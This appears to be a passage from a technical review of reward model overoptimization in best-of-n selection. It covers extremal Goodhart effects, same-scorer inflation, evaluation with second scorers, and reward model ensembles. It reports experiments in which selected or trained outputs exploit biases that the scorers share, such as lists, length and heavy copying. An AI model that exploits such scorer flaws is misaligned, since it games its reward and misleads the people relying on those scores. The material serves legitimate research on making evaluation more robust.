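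| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls towards 0% |

The framework also explains why heavy-tailed scores are not always harmful. If correct answers supply the heavy tail, more selection helps.

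To estimate when wrong answers take over, Yano and colleagues use √(2 log n) for the largest of n standard normal values and set the two groups' maxima equal:

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

In the example above, where the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this gives n* = 7. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. Both figures are too low because √(2 log n) overstates the typical maximum. Setting the expected maxima equal gives about 50 and 40,000. With either method, a modest change in spread shifts the crossover by a factor of several hundred, so two reward models of similar overall accuracy could show declines at very different n.

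Yano and colleagues used six reward models that ranked near the top of a recent benchmark to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. The main exception was one of the smaller reward models. According to the table, this pattern makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows.

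The variance is only indirect evidence about the upper tail, though. Wrong answers range from near misses to gibberish, and a reward model that gives gibberish very low scores increases the variance of wrong answers' scores without making any of those answers more likely to be selected. In the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, the scores of Llama's texts had their longer tail on the low side. A better test would compare only the top scores of the two groups. But Yano and colleagues found that accuracy falls with n in some of their settings, most often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, so the larger variance is not always confined to the low scores.

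### The same answers with altered input to the scorer

A more direct way to study the cause is to keep the answers fixed and change how they are presented to the reward model. Gui and colleagues did this with two reward models in the MATH-500 experiment where Tulu-3 8B's accuracy fell by six points. Besides the normal format, they tried the answer alone as a user's message, a masked version that keeps the normal roles but replaces the question with a placeholder, and a shuffled version that pairs each answer with the wrong question.

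| Reward model and input | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% minus average (points) | Best n | Loss by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, normal | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Tulu-3 8B, answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Tulu-3 8B, masked | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Tulu-3 8B, shuffled | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Skywork 4B, normal | 81% | +8.4 | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B, answer only | 80% | +10.1 | 256 | none |
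| Skywork 4B, masked | 79% | +8.9 | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B, shuffled | 64% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 |

Only the six-point loss is larger than chance could explain. In that condition, the top 1% of answers were less accurate than average (interval 1.3 to 4.8 points below), which independent error cannot cause. The missing question cannot be the whole cause either, because the top 1% were well above average in the masked version. The change of role is therefore the main remaining explanation.

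This looks like extremal Goodhart in that the reward model received input unlike its training data, although the experimenters, not selection, supplied that input. The fault was also not limited to extreme scores. By the exact estimate, accuracy peaked at n = 3, which places the turn in the rank curve at around the 75th percentile, compared with about the 99th for the normal format. The same change of format does not always cause a large decline. On the easier GSM8K problems, Tulu's answer-only accuracy fell by only 0.2 points after its peak.

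### A robot controller with known errors

In most experiments nobody knows what errors the scorer makes, so in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately add errors to the scorer. Their reference policy is π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision it proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

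They disturbed the scorer in three ways. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. An undisturbed copy of the simulator, using the same scoring rule, supplied the true reward. When the task was to place a frying pan and the positions were noisy, raising n from 5 to 75 increased the winner's proxy reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while its true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Selection with an undisturbed scorer completed the task every time at large n.

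Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways of selecting an unsafe movement. The scorer may predict the danger but still give the movement the highest score because it makes good progress, which can happen even with a perfect simulator. Or it may fail to predict the danger. To isolate these missed dangers, they used a rule that picks the movement with the most progress among those predicted to be safe. With noisy positions, this rule chose an unsafe movement at 95 decisions when n = 5 and at 161 when n = 75. The counts leave out decisions where no candidate was predicted to be safe, so some of the rise may come from decisions where the first such candidate appeared after the first five. With the original selection rule, missed dangers also rose, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

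The noise in the positions was random, but the error it caused in the safety score was not independent of quality. The safety score runs from −1 to 0, and a movement predicted to be safe gets 0, so noise can only lower the score of a truly safe movement but can raise the score of an unsafe one. Any scorer that computes a bounded score from noisy inputs will have error that depends on quality to some degree.

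The declines were not typical of the experiment. Across all 60 test cases and all three kinds of error, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. Khattar and colleagues selected the individual declines they report for the strength of the effect, and each single-task figure comes from ten attempts.

### Observations that separate the causes

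The rank curve near the top is the easiest thing to check, because it can be drawn from an existing pool of labelled answers. If the top 1% of answers are worse than average, the error depends on quality. If they are worse than the top 10% but not worse than average, the error could be heavy-tailed or depend on quality, and distinguishing the two requires more information about the errors.

A stronger test is to have people judge the answers that best-of-n selects, then train a new reward model on those judgments. If the old model overrated a recognizable kind of bad answer, the new one can learn to score that kind lower, and true reward should start to fall at a larger n. If the overrated answers had nothing in common, correcting them would not help with the next batch. A fair comparison would train another model on the same number of labels for unselected answers, since more data of any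 kind improves a reward model.

Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of such retraining for reinforcement learning. Assuming that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up, they found that retraining reduces the loss from the β term but does not change the α term. Under the same assumptions, the best-of-n law gives a gain of d(α − β·d/k) after k rounds. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 3, three rounds would raise the gain from 0.75 to 2.25. This is a prediction, and Gao and colleagues left testing its assumptions to later work.

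Another test is to train a second proxy on separate comparisons and use it to score the first proxy's winners. If those winners scored highly because of random errors in the first set of labels, the second proxy should not overrate them. If it does, the error is more systematic. Different reward models often share biases, but the test can miss a bias that only the first proxy has.

Gui and colleagues compared the overrated wrong Python programs in their survey, those in the top four by score, with the other wrong programs. The overrated ones were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, to define the required function and to document it. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code, and 13 points less likely to contain examples or test assertions. But in the failing answer-only condition on MATH-500, the top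 answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and marked a final answer less often, so a simple preference for length cannot explain both failures.

Shared features alone do not prove dependence. A bonus for explanatory text would act as independent noise if right and wrong programs were equally likely to include it. The comparisons also do not show that the reward models responded to these features, since something else may distinguish the same programs. Adding explanatory text to some programs, removing it from others and rescoring them would test this directly.

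## Why the selecting reward model overstates the quality of its own choices

Best-of-n selects an answer because its score is high, so the score tends to overstate the answer's quality. Reporting that score as the result leads to same-scorer inflation, where the scoring error that helped the answer get selected is counted as quality.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes the same bias in business decisions. In its example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 64 such options, the highest estimate would average 2.34.

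The inflation grows with the number of candidates, so it also distorts comparisons between searches of different sizes. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates this for AI systems tuned on a benchmark. Scoring the winning system on the data used to select it inflated its score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50, while scoring it on separate data kept the bias within 0.4 points. For the same reason, a reward model's average score for its own picks rises from best-of-4 to best-of-64 whether or not the answers improve.

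### What a second scorer measures

In the earlier example with normal error, true reward R and error Z both have variance 1. The best of 64 answers has an average score of 3.31 and an average true reward of 1.66. Suppose a second scorer, which played no part in the selection, gives each answer the score

T = R + Z₂,

where Z₂ averages zero, is independent of R and has correlation ρ with Z. For jointly normal variables centered on zero, the average of T among answers with score S = s is s·Cov(T, S)/Var(S). The second scorer's average for the winner is therefore

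winner's proxy reward × ( Var(R) + Cov(Z, Z₂) ) / ( Var(R) + Var(Z) ).

If Z₂ also has variance 1, the fraction is (1 + ρ)/2.

| Correlation ρ between the errors | Second scorer's average at n = 64 | Excess over true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.49 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 2.98 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

In general, the share of the original inflation that remains is Cov(Z, Z₂)/Var(Z), or ρ·σ₂/σ, where σ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. If the errors are of equal size, the share is ρ. It doesn't depend on n, so the remaining inflation grows with n. At ρ = 0.5, the remaining inflation rises from 0.83 at n = 64 to 1.15 at n = 1,000.

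The second scorer's noise biases the result only to the extent that it correlates with the selecting model's error. Independent noise averages out over many prompts, however large it is. A rough scorer with unrelated errors can therefore be a better check than an accurate one that shares the selecting model's mistakes.

When ρ is 0.5, the winner's average score falls from 3.31 to 2.49, which removes only half of the inflation. Researchers can't tell from the two averages alone how much remains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that adding more scorers does not solve this. Any quantity that varies between answers can be added to their true quality and subtracted from every scorer's error without changing any score, so the scores alone cannot reveal an error that every scorer shares.

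If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the winner's score is too high, but the choice of winner is unaffected. Subtracting the average score of unselected answers to that prompt removes this error, so reporting the gain from selection is safer than reporting the winner's raw score.

### Correcting the estimate leaves the winner unchanged

If the error is normal and its size is known, one can correct the inflation without a second scorer. In the example, the correction halves the score, from 3.31 to 1.66. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments of this kind.

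Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the same answer wins. More generally, the best estimate for an answer with score s is

μ + k·(s − μ),

where μ is the average quality of the group the answer comes from and k is the share of that group's score variance due to true reward. The adjusted winner can differ from the original one only if μ or k differs between candidates. Suppose true reward has variance 1 and averages zero, and the error variance is 3 for long answers and 1 for short ones. A long answer that scores 3 then has an estimated quality of 0.75, and a short answer that scores 2 has an estimated quality of 1. The short answer should win. If the errors are instead the same size (k = ½) but answers with a worked example average 1 in quality and the others average 0, an answer with an example and a score of 2 (estimate 1.5) beats one without an example and a score of 2.5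 (estimate 1.25).

This rule assumes normal error. If the error is heavy-tailed, expected true reward can fall as the score rises, so the highest-scoring candidate may not be the best choice even when μ and k are the same for every candidate.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, points out that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option one picks, not on its estimated value. A corrected estimate still matters for other decisions, such as whether the gain from best-of-64 justifies generating 64 answers.

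*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on a related selection problem. A language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the version that produced the most correct answers on a small test set won. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage over the other versions was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking it brought the average within 0.6 points of the result on held-out questions. But the estimated shrinkage factor varied considerably between runs, and using shrunken estimates to decide whether to adopt a new version did no better over complete runs than adopting any version with a higher score.

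### What each evaluation design removes

The same experiments indicate roughly how much a score can drop under independent evaluation. After repeated rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also examined two published prompt optimizers, whose scores on 16 validation questions overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. In these cases the error came mostly from chance in a small sample, and testing on new questions removed it. A reward model's errors also come from its training data, its design and the judgments it imitates, and each way of rescoring the winner removes only some of them.

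| Second scorer | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on a separate data split | Accidents of the first split's comparisons and labels | Labelers' biases; faults of the shared model type and training method |
| Reward model from another developer | Many faults specific to the first model and its data | Faults common to reward models |
| LLM judge (a general language model that grades answers) | Many faults specific to trained reward models | Faults common to language models |
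| Answer checker | Effects of style and length on the score | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right result |
| Fresh human labels | Failures to predict human judgment | Errors that people make themselves |

Evaluating the choice with a model trained on a separate data split requires no outside scorer, but it can fail completely. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model fits historical data almost perfectly and predicts the best outcome for the most extreme treatment, even though that treatment achieves nothing. A straight line fitted to separate data makes the same false prediction. Likewise, proxies trained on two halves of the same preference data may both overrate extremely long answers.

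Adding an outside reward model takes little extra work, because the estimator that computes best-of-n results from one pool of answers also works with a second scorer's values in place of true reward, as *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has newly trained reward models choose the best of 8 answers, then scores the choices with two open reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Using two scorers protects against the peculiarities of either one, but not against a fault that both share with the selecting model.

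The choice of outside scorer can also decide the result. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out scorers from different model families and found that the scorers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When the correlation is negative, a gain according to one scorer can easily be a loss according to the other. The answers came from small language models, so the scorers may agree more or less on answers from stronger ones.

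*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that LLM judges overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. If the selecting reward model also scores that wrong answer highly, the judge will still mark it correct.

Where a right answer exists, an answer checker is the cleanest test because it has no learned preferences to share with the reward model. For other tasks, fresh human labels are the next best test. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 12,190 votes from users comparing the answers of different language models. Nine of the models were copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained with a different reward model to favor the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 16. Even so, voters rated four of the nine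 slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. The voters judged the trained models and not the selected answers, so the training method may account for some of the missing improvement.

Even fresh labels don't remove all of the error. If people prefer confident answers, a reward model trained on their judgments will score those answers too highly, and so will new judges from the same population.

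### How strongly scorers' errors correlate

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes. The judges chose which of two answers was better, and a choice counted as a mistake if it differed from the benchmark's label. The judges included five open-weight models with up to about 9 billion parameters and six frontier models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

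These correlations are between right and wrong votes, so they are not directly the ρ in the formula. Judges with independent errors still tend to fail on the same pairs, because answers close in quality are hard for all of them. The last column gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the judges' score errors, based on their average accuracies (89% for the frontier models and 66% for the open-weight ones) and assuming that quality and errors are normally distributed.

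| Pair of judges | Correlation between mistakes | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Two open-weight models | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| One frontier and one open-weight model | 0.07 | about 0 |

On these figures, selecting with one frontier judge and evaluating with another would leave nearly half of the inflation. Using judges from different providers would hardly help, since three Gemini models correlated at 0.40 with one another. Selecting with a small open-weight judge and evaluating with a frontier one would remove almost all of the inflation. However, none of these judges was a reward model trained to output a score, so the figures may not apply to best-of-n with a learned reward model.

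The frontier figure may also be too high, because a wrong benchmark label makes every judge that gives the right answer appear mistaken. If 3% of the labels were wrong, and two judges erred independently on 5% of pairs, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few bad labels matter much less.

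Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for numerical scores. Estimating each scorer's error by subtracting a noisy reference score adds the same noise to every estimate, which looks like an error that all the scorers share. If two scorers have independent errors of variance 1 and the reference has independent noise of variance 1, the scorers' measured errors correlate at 0.5. Measuring one scorer's error against one reference and the other's against a second reference with unrelated noise, for example a checker and a held-out judge, removes the effect.

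*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that even different kinds of automatic judge share errors. LLM judges also made nearly all the errors that a cheaper, specialized "decision model" made with confidence. The paper lists shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data are not enough to tell these causes apart.

### Pairwise accuracy as a guide to best-of-n

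Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. If errors were normal and independent of true reward, this number would be enough to predict best-of-n. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relation as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a closed form:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√k)/π,

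where k is again the share of score variance due to true reward. At every n, best-of-n then achieves a fraction √k of the gain that a perfect scorer would achieve.

| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the perfect scorer's gain | 31% | 59% | 71% | 81% | 95% |

Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different fraction of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they compared the gain in gold score from best-of-1,280 selection by the proxy with the gain from selection by the gold model itself.

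Across these pairs, accuracy and the share of the gain achieved had a rank correlation of 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems too harsh, but proxies of similar accuracy did sometimes achieve very different gains. True reward hardly fell as n grew with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, which independent normal error cannot cause.

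Accuracy can also mislead because it averages over all kinds of pairs, while best-of-n at large n depends on the highest scores. The earlier example, where wrong answers had larger errors, shows this. The experiment by Wen and colleagues does not show this effect clearly, because accuracy predicted best-of-n results most closely when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, not when they included the very best answers. Since the proxies differed only in random label noise, their errors may have been similar at all levels of quality.

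The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts best-of-n results. For best-of-n results on mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly.

The correlation between scores and quality across a whole dataset can mislead, because it can be high when the scores reflect which prompts get good answers but don't separate better from worse answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels but only 0.27 within a prompt. Under the normal model, selection with this judge would achieve 27% of the possible gain, a share equal to the within-prompt correlation. It achieved 21% in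 best-of-4 selection over 5,000 prompts. The judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons, which probably explains part of the shortfall. In a separate best-of-2 test, having the judge compare the two answers directly raised the share from 21% to 61%.

The strongest evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts its best-of-n results comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. On most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models select the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter language model on seven other benchmarks, most of which check the answers automatically. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well.

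The correlation is higher partly because the 113 reward models varied widely in quality and averaging over many tasks smoothed out their individual weaknesses. A benchmark that separates good reward models from poor ones in such a group can still fail to separate two good ones. Malik and colleagues also tested best-of-n only at n = 16, which is too small to reveal a fault that appears only at the very highest scores.

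## Reward model ensembles and the errors their members share

A second scorer with different errors gives a better estimate of the winner's quality, but only after best-of-n has chosen it. An ensemble uses several reward models, called members, to make the choice itself. Every member scores every candidate, a rule combines each candidate's scores into one number, and the candidate with the highest number wins. If one member overrates an answer by accident, the others can outweigh it, but the ensemble still overrates any answer that all its members overrate.

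### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If S₁ to S_k are the k members' scores for an answer, the rules select the answer with the highest value of

mean: S̄ = (S₁ + … + S_k) / k,

lowest score: min(S₁, …, S_k),

penalized mean: S̄ − λ·V, with V = (1/k)·Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)².

V is the variance of the members' scores, a measure of how much they disagree. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median, and they subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance.

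The rules can pick three different winners from three candidates, as in this invented example with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.0, 0.0 | **2.0** | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.20 |
| C | 1.0, 1.6, 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | **1.48** |

The scores are the same whether the third member gave A a low score because of a real mistake or because A is a good answer of a kind missing from that member's training. Choosing A by the mean was a bad choice in the first case but may have been the best choice in the second.

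The members' scores also need a common zero point. Training leaves the zero point free, so each member's scores for the answers to a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but they can change the winner under the other two rules. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

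### The limit on averaging

Suppose each member's error has a shared part C, the same for every member, and a private part Uᵢ:

Sᵢ = R + C + Uᵢ.

All the parts are independent and average zero. The shared error has variance c, and each private error has variance u. The mean score is R + C + (U₁ + … + U_k)/k. The sum of the private errors has variance k·u, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

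error variance of the mean = c + u/k.

More members shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If everything is normally distributed and true reward has variance 1, the winner's expected true reward is

m(n) / √(1 + c + u/k),

where m(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal values. With n = 64 and c = u = 0.5, this gives the following results.

| Members | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Gap |
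|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.88 | 1.04 |
| Infinitely many | 2.87 | 1.91 | 0.96 |

A scorer with no error would reach a true reward of 2.34, so even an infinite ensemble achieves only 37% of the possible improvement over a single model. An ensemble of five reduces the gap between proxy and true reward by a third but raises true reward by only 12%.

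Afrin and Shihab express the limit as an effective number of members,

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ),

where ρ = c/(c + u) is the correlation between two members' errors. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no ensemble is worth more than two. They estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four real reward models: two versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral. They measured errors against another learned scorer, whose own noise looks like shared error, so the true number may be higher.

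A similar limit applies to choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, assume that each member's margin in favor of the right answer is normal with mean 1 and variance σ², and that any two margins have correlation η. An equally weighted ensemble then chooses correctly with probability

Φ( √( k / (σ²·(1 + η(k − 1))) ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. With σ² = 2 and η = 0.5, one member is right 76% of the time, five are right 82% of the time, and the limit is 84%. Five independent members would reach 94%.

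### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Subtracting the mean score from one member's score gives

Sᵢ − S̄ = Uᵢ − (U₁ + … + U_k)/k.

True reward and the shared error both cancel, so the expected disagreement V is u·(k − 1)/k, whatever the size of the shared error. With five members and u = 0.5, V is 0.4 whether c is 0.5 or 50. If every member gives three extra points for a bulleted list, this raises all their scores equally, so neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement removes the extra points.

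Penalizing disagreement doesn't help with private errors either if they are normal and equally large on every answer. V is then independent of the mean score, the true reward and the error of the mean, so subtracting V only adds noise. Using each answer's lowest score also does slightly worse than using the mean. In the example with five members and n = 64, it gives a true reward of about 1.8, compared with 1.85 for the mean.

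Cautious rules become useful when private errors are occasionally very large. Suppose each of five members independently gives a wildly high score to one answer in 1,000. Averaging makes these errors about five times as common and one-fifth as large, which may still be large enough for the answer to be selected. The lowest score is wildly high only if all five members make this error on the same answer, which happens for one answer in 10¹⁵. Similarly, the mean of five independent Student-t errors with ν = 3 still has a ν = 3 tail, while the lowest of the five has an upper tail like ν = 15. A disagreement penalty also helps if members disagree most about bad answers.

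Taking the lowest score can also reject good answers. If each member independently underrates 5% of good answers, the lowest of five scores is too low for 23% of them. Unusual answers are especially likely to be rejected, because the members were trained on few similar examples and their scores are likely to differ. A correct proof by an uncommon method can lose to a routine one that every member scores fairly high.

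Ensemble members can also disagree because people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits ensembles to the fraction of people who preferred each answer. Ensembles of two to four members already matched those fractions better than any single reward model that always predicts the majority preference could, and the improvement tapered off at around six members. Penalizing disagreement in such an ensemble would steer best-of-n away from answers that divide people, even if many of them strongly prefer those answers.

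### Five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with openly available models. The reference policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 comparisons. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

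In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. All five members learned from the same flipped labels, so averaging could not remove errors that the flips caused in all of them. The flips were also random, whereas human judges make some mistakes consistently.

The experiments went up to best-of-12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average for single members by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when some were flipped. With flipped labels, the gold score rose and then fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean score. It showed no such decline when they were selected by the lowest score or by the penalized mean at λ = 0.5.

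The rules differed much less in how often they beat a single member. In the noisy condition, answers chosen by the mean had a higher gold score than a single member's choices for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the lowest score and 58.2% for the penalized mean. These differences are smaller than the variation across the five single members used as opponents. Ensembles still beat single members when the reward models were larger. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won 72.3% of comparisons and the penalized mean won 73.8%.

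Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. The results were not very sensitive to λ. However, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe without label noise, even at n = 12,500, so most of the evidence that cautious rules prevent it comes from experiments with artificially added label noise.

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. In the individual curves for five reward models trained in the same way, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Five models are too few to refute the hypothesis, but this result is evidence against using small differences in validation loss to predict robustness.

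### Changing the pretraining seed

A fine-tuning seed changes only the last stage of training. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied pretraining, in which a language model learns from general text before training on preference data. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size started from different random values and trained on different samples of the same text collection. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

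The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points for the largest models on Reddit summaries. Yet two of these models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared their pretraining.

Scoring the selected summaries with other reward models shows how much of the error was specific to the selecting model. Best-of-64 selection raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 points on average. The gain was 1.96 points, or 11% smaller, when measured by reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points, or 24% smaller, when measured by models with a different pretraining seed. The 1.68 points still include any inflation from the preference data that all the models shared.

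Ensembles of five followed the same pattern. A reward model based on T5-XXL, the largest standard T5 model, compared each selected summary with an unselected one. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model had selected it, and more often when any of the ensembles had.

| Rule | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
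| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Diversity in pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule for combining the members' scores. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for some of the smaller reward models.

The variance formula explains these gains surprisingly well. If 24% of a member's score variance is private, averaging five members leaves 81% of the original variance, which multiplies the winner's true reward by 1/√0.81, a rise of about 11%. With 11% private variance, the rise is about 5%. The pretraining ensemble should therefore improve on a single member 2.3 times as much as the fine-tuning ensemble does. Measured by the XXL evaluator, it improved 2.2 times as much. The same calculation for both preference tasks and all three sizes gives these ratios.

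| Task | Reward model size | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (n = 64) | 220 million | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Summaries (n = 64) | 770 million | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Summaries (n = 64) | 3 billion | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Helpful dialogue (n = 32) | 220 million | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Helpful dialogue (n = 32) | 770 million | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Helpful dialogue (n = 32) | 3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 |

For the largest models on summaries, the formula implies that more pretraining seeds could add at most about 15%, and five seeds already provide three-quarters of that.

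The XXL evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share their biases. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, as a judge. Its ratings favored responses selected by ensembles over those selected by single reward models on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles had a clear advantage over fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, but the differences between ensembles on dialogue were not statistically significant.

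### Biases that every member had

Even in the pretraining ensembles, the members shared biases. Eisenstein and colleagues found these biases by using reinforcement learning to train language models against the ensemble and against each member separately. Reinforcement learning moves a language model much further from the reference policy than best-of-64 does, so the biases are easier to see.

- In dialogue, answers increasingly took the form of lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether judges had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50% for three of the members and for the ensemble.
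- Summaries trained for quality became about twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

Best-of-n can exploit the same biases if the reference policy produces answers with the features that the reward models overrate. If 8% of its answers are lists, a sample of 32 contains at least one list 93% of the time. A bonus for lists that the reward models share can then often determine which answer is selected.

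Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases like those in the training data but extrapolate the same way to answers far from it. For example, judges slightly preferred summaries that copied more from the source text, and all members appear to have extended that preference to much heavier copying. Changing a member's seed doesn't add examples of summaries that copy too much to its training data.

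### Mixing different kinds of scorer

Combining reward models from different developers might remove more of the shared error. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit reward models. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but every model had at least one weak category. An ensemble can compensate for these weaknesses where they differ, but some overlap. In a category called hedge stripping, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs and another in only 40%.

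Models from different developers can still make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that the errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. Comparing models' errors on labeled answers is a safer way to choose ensemble members than relying on differences in developer.

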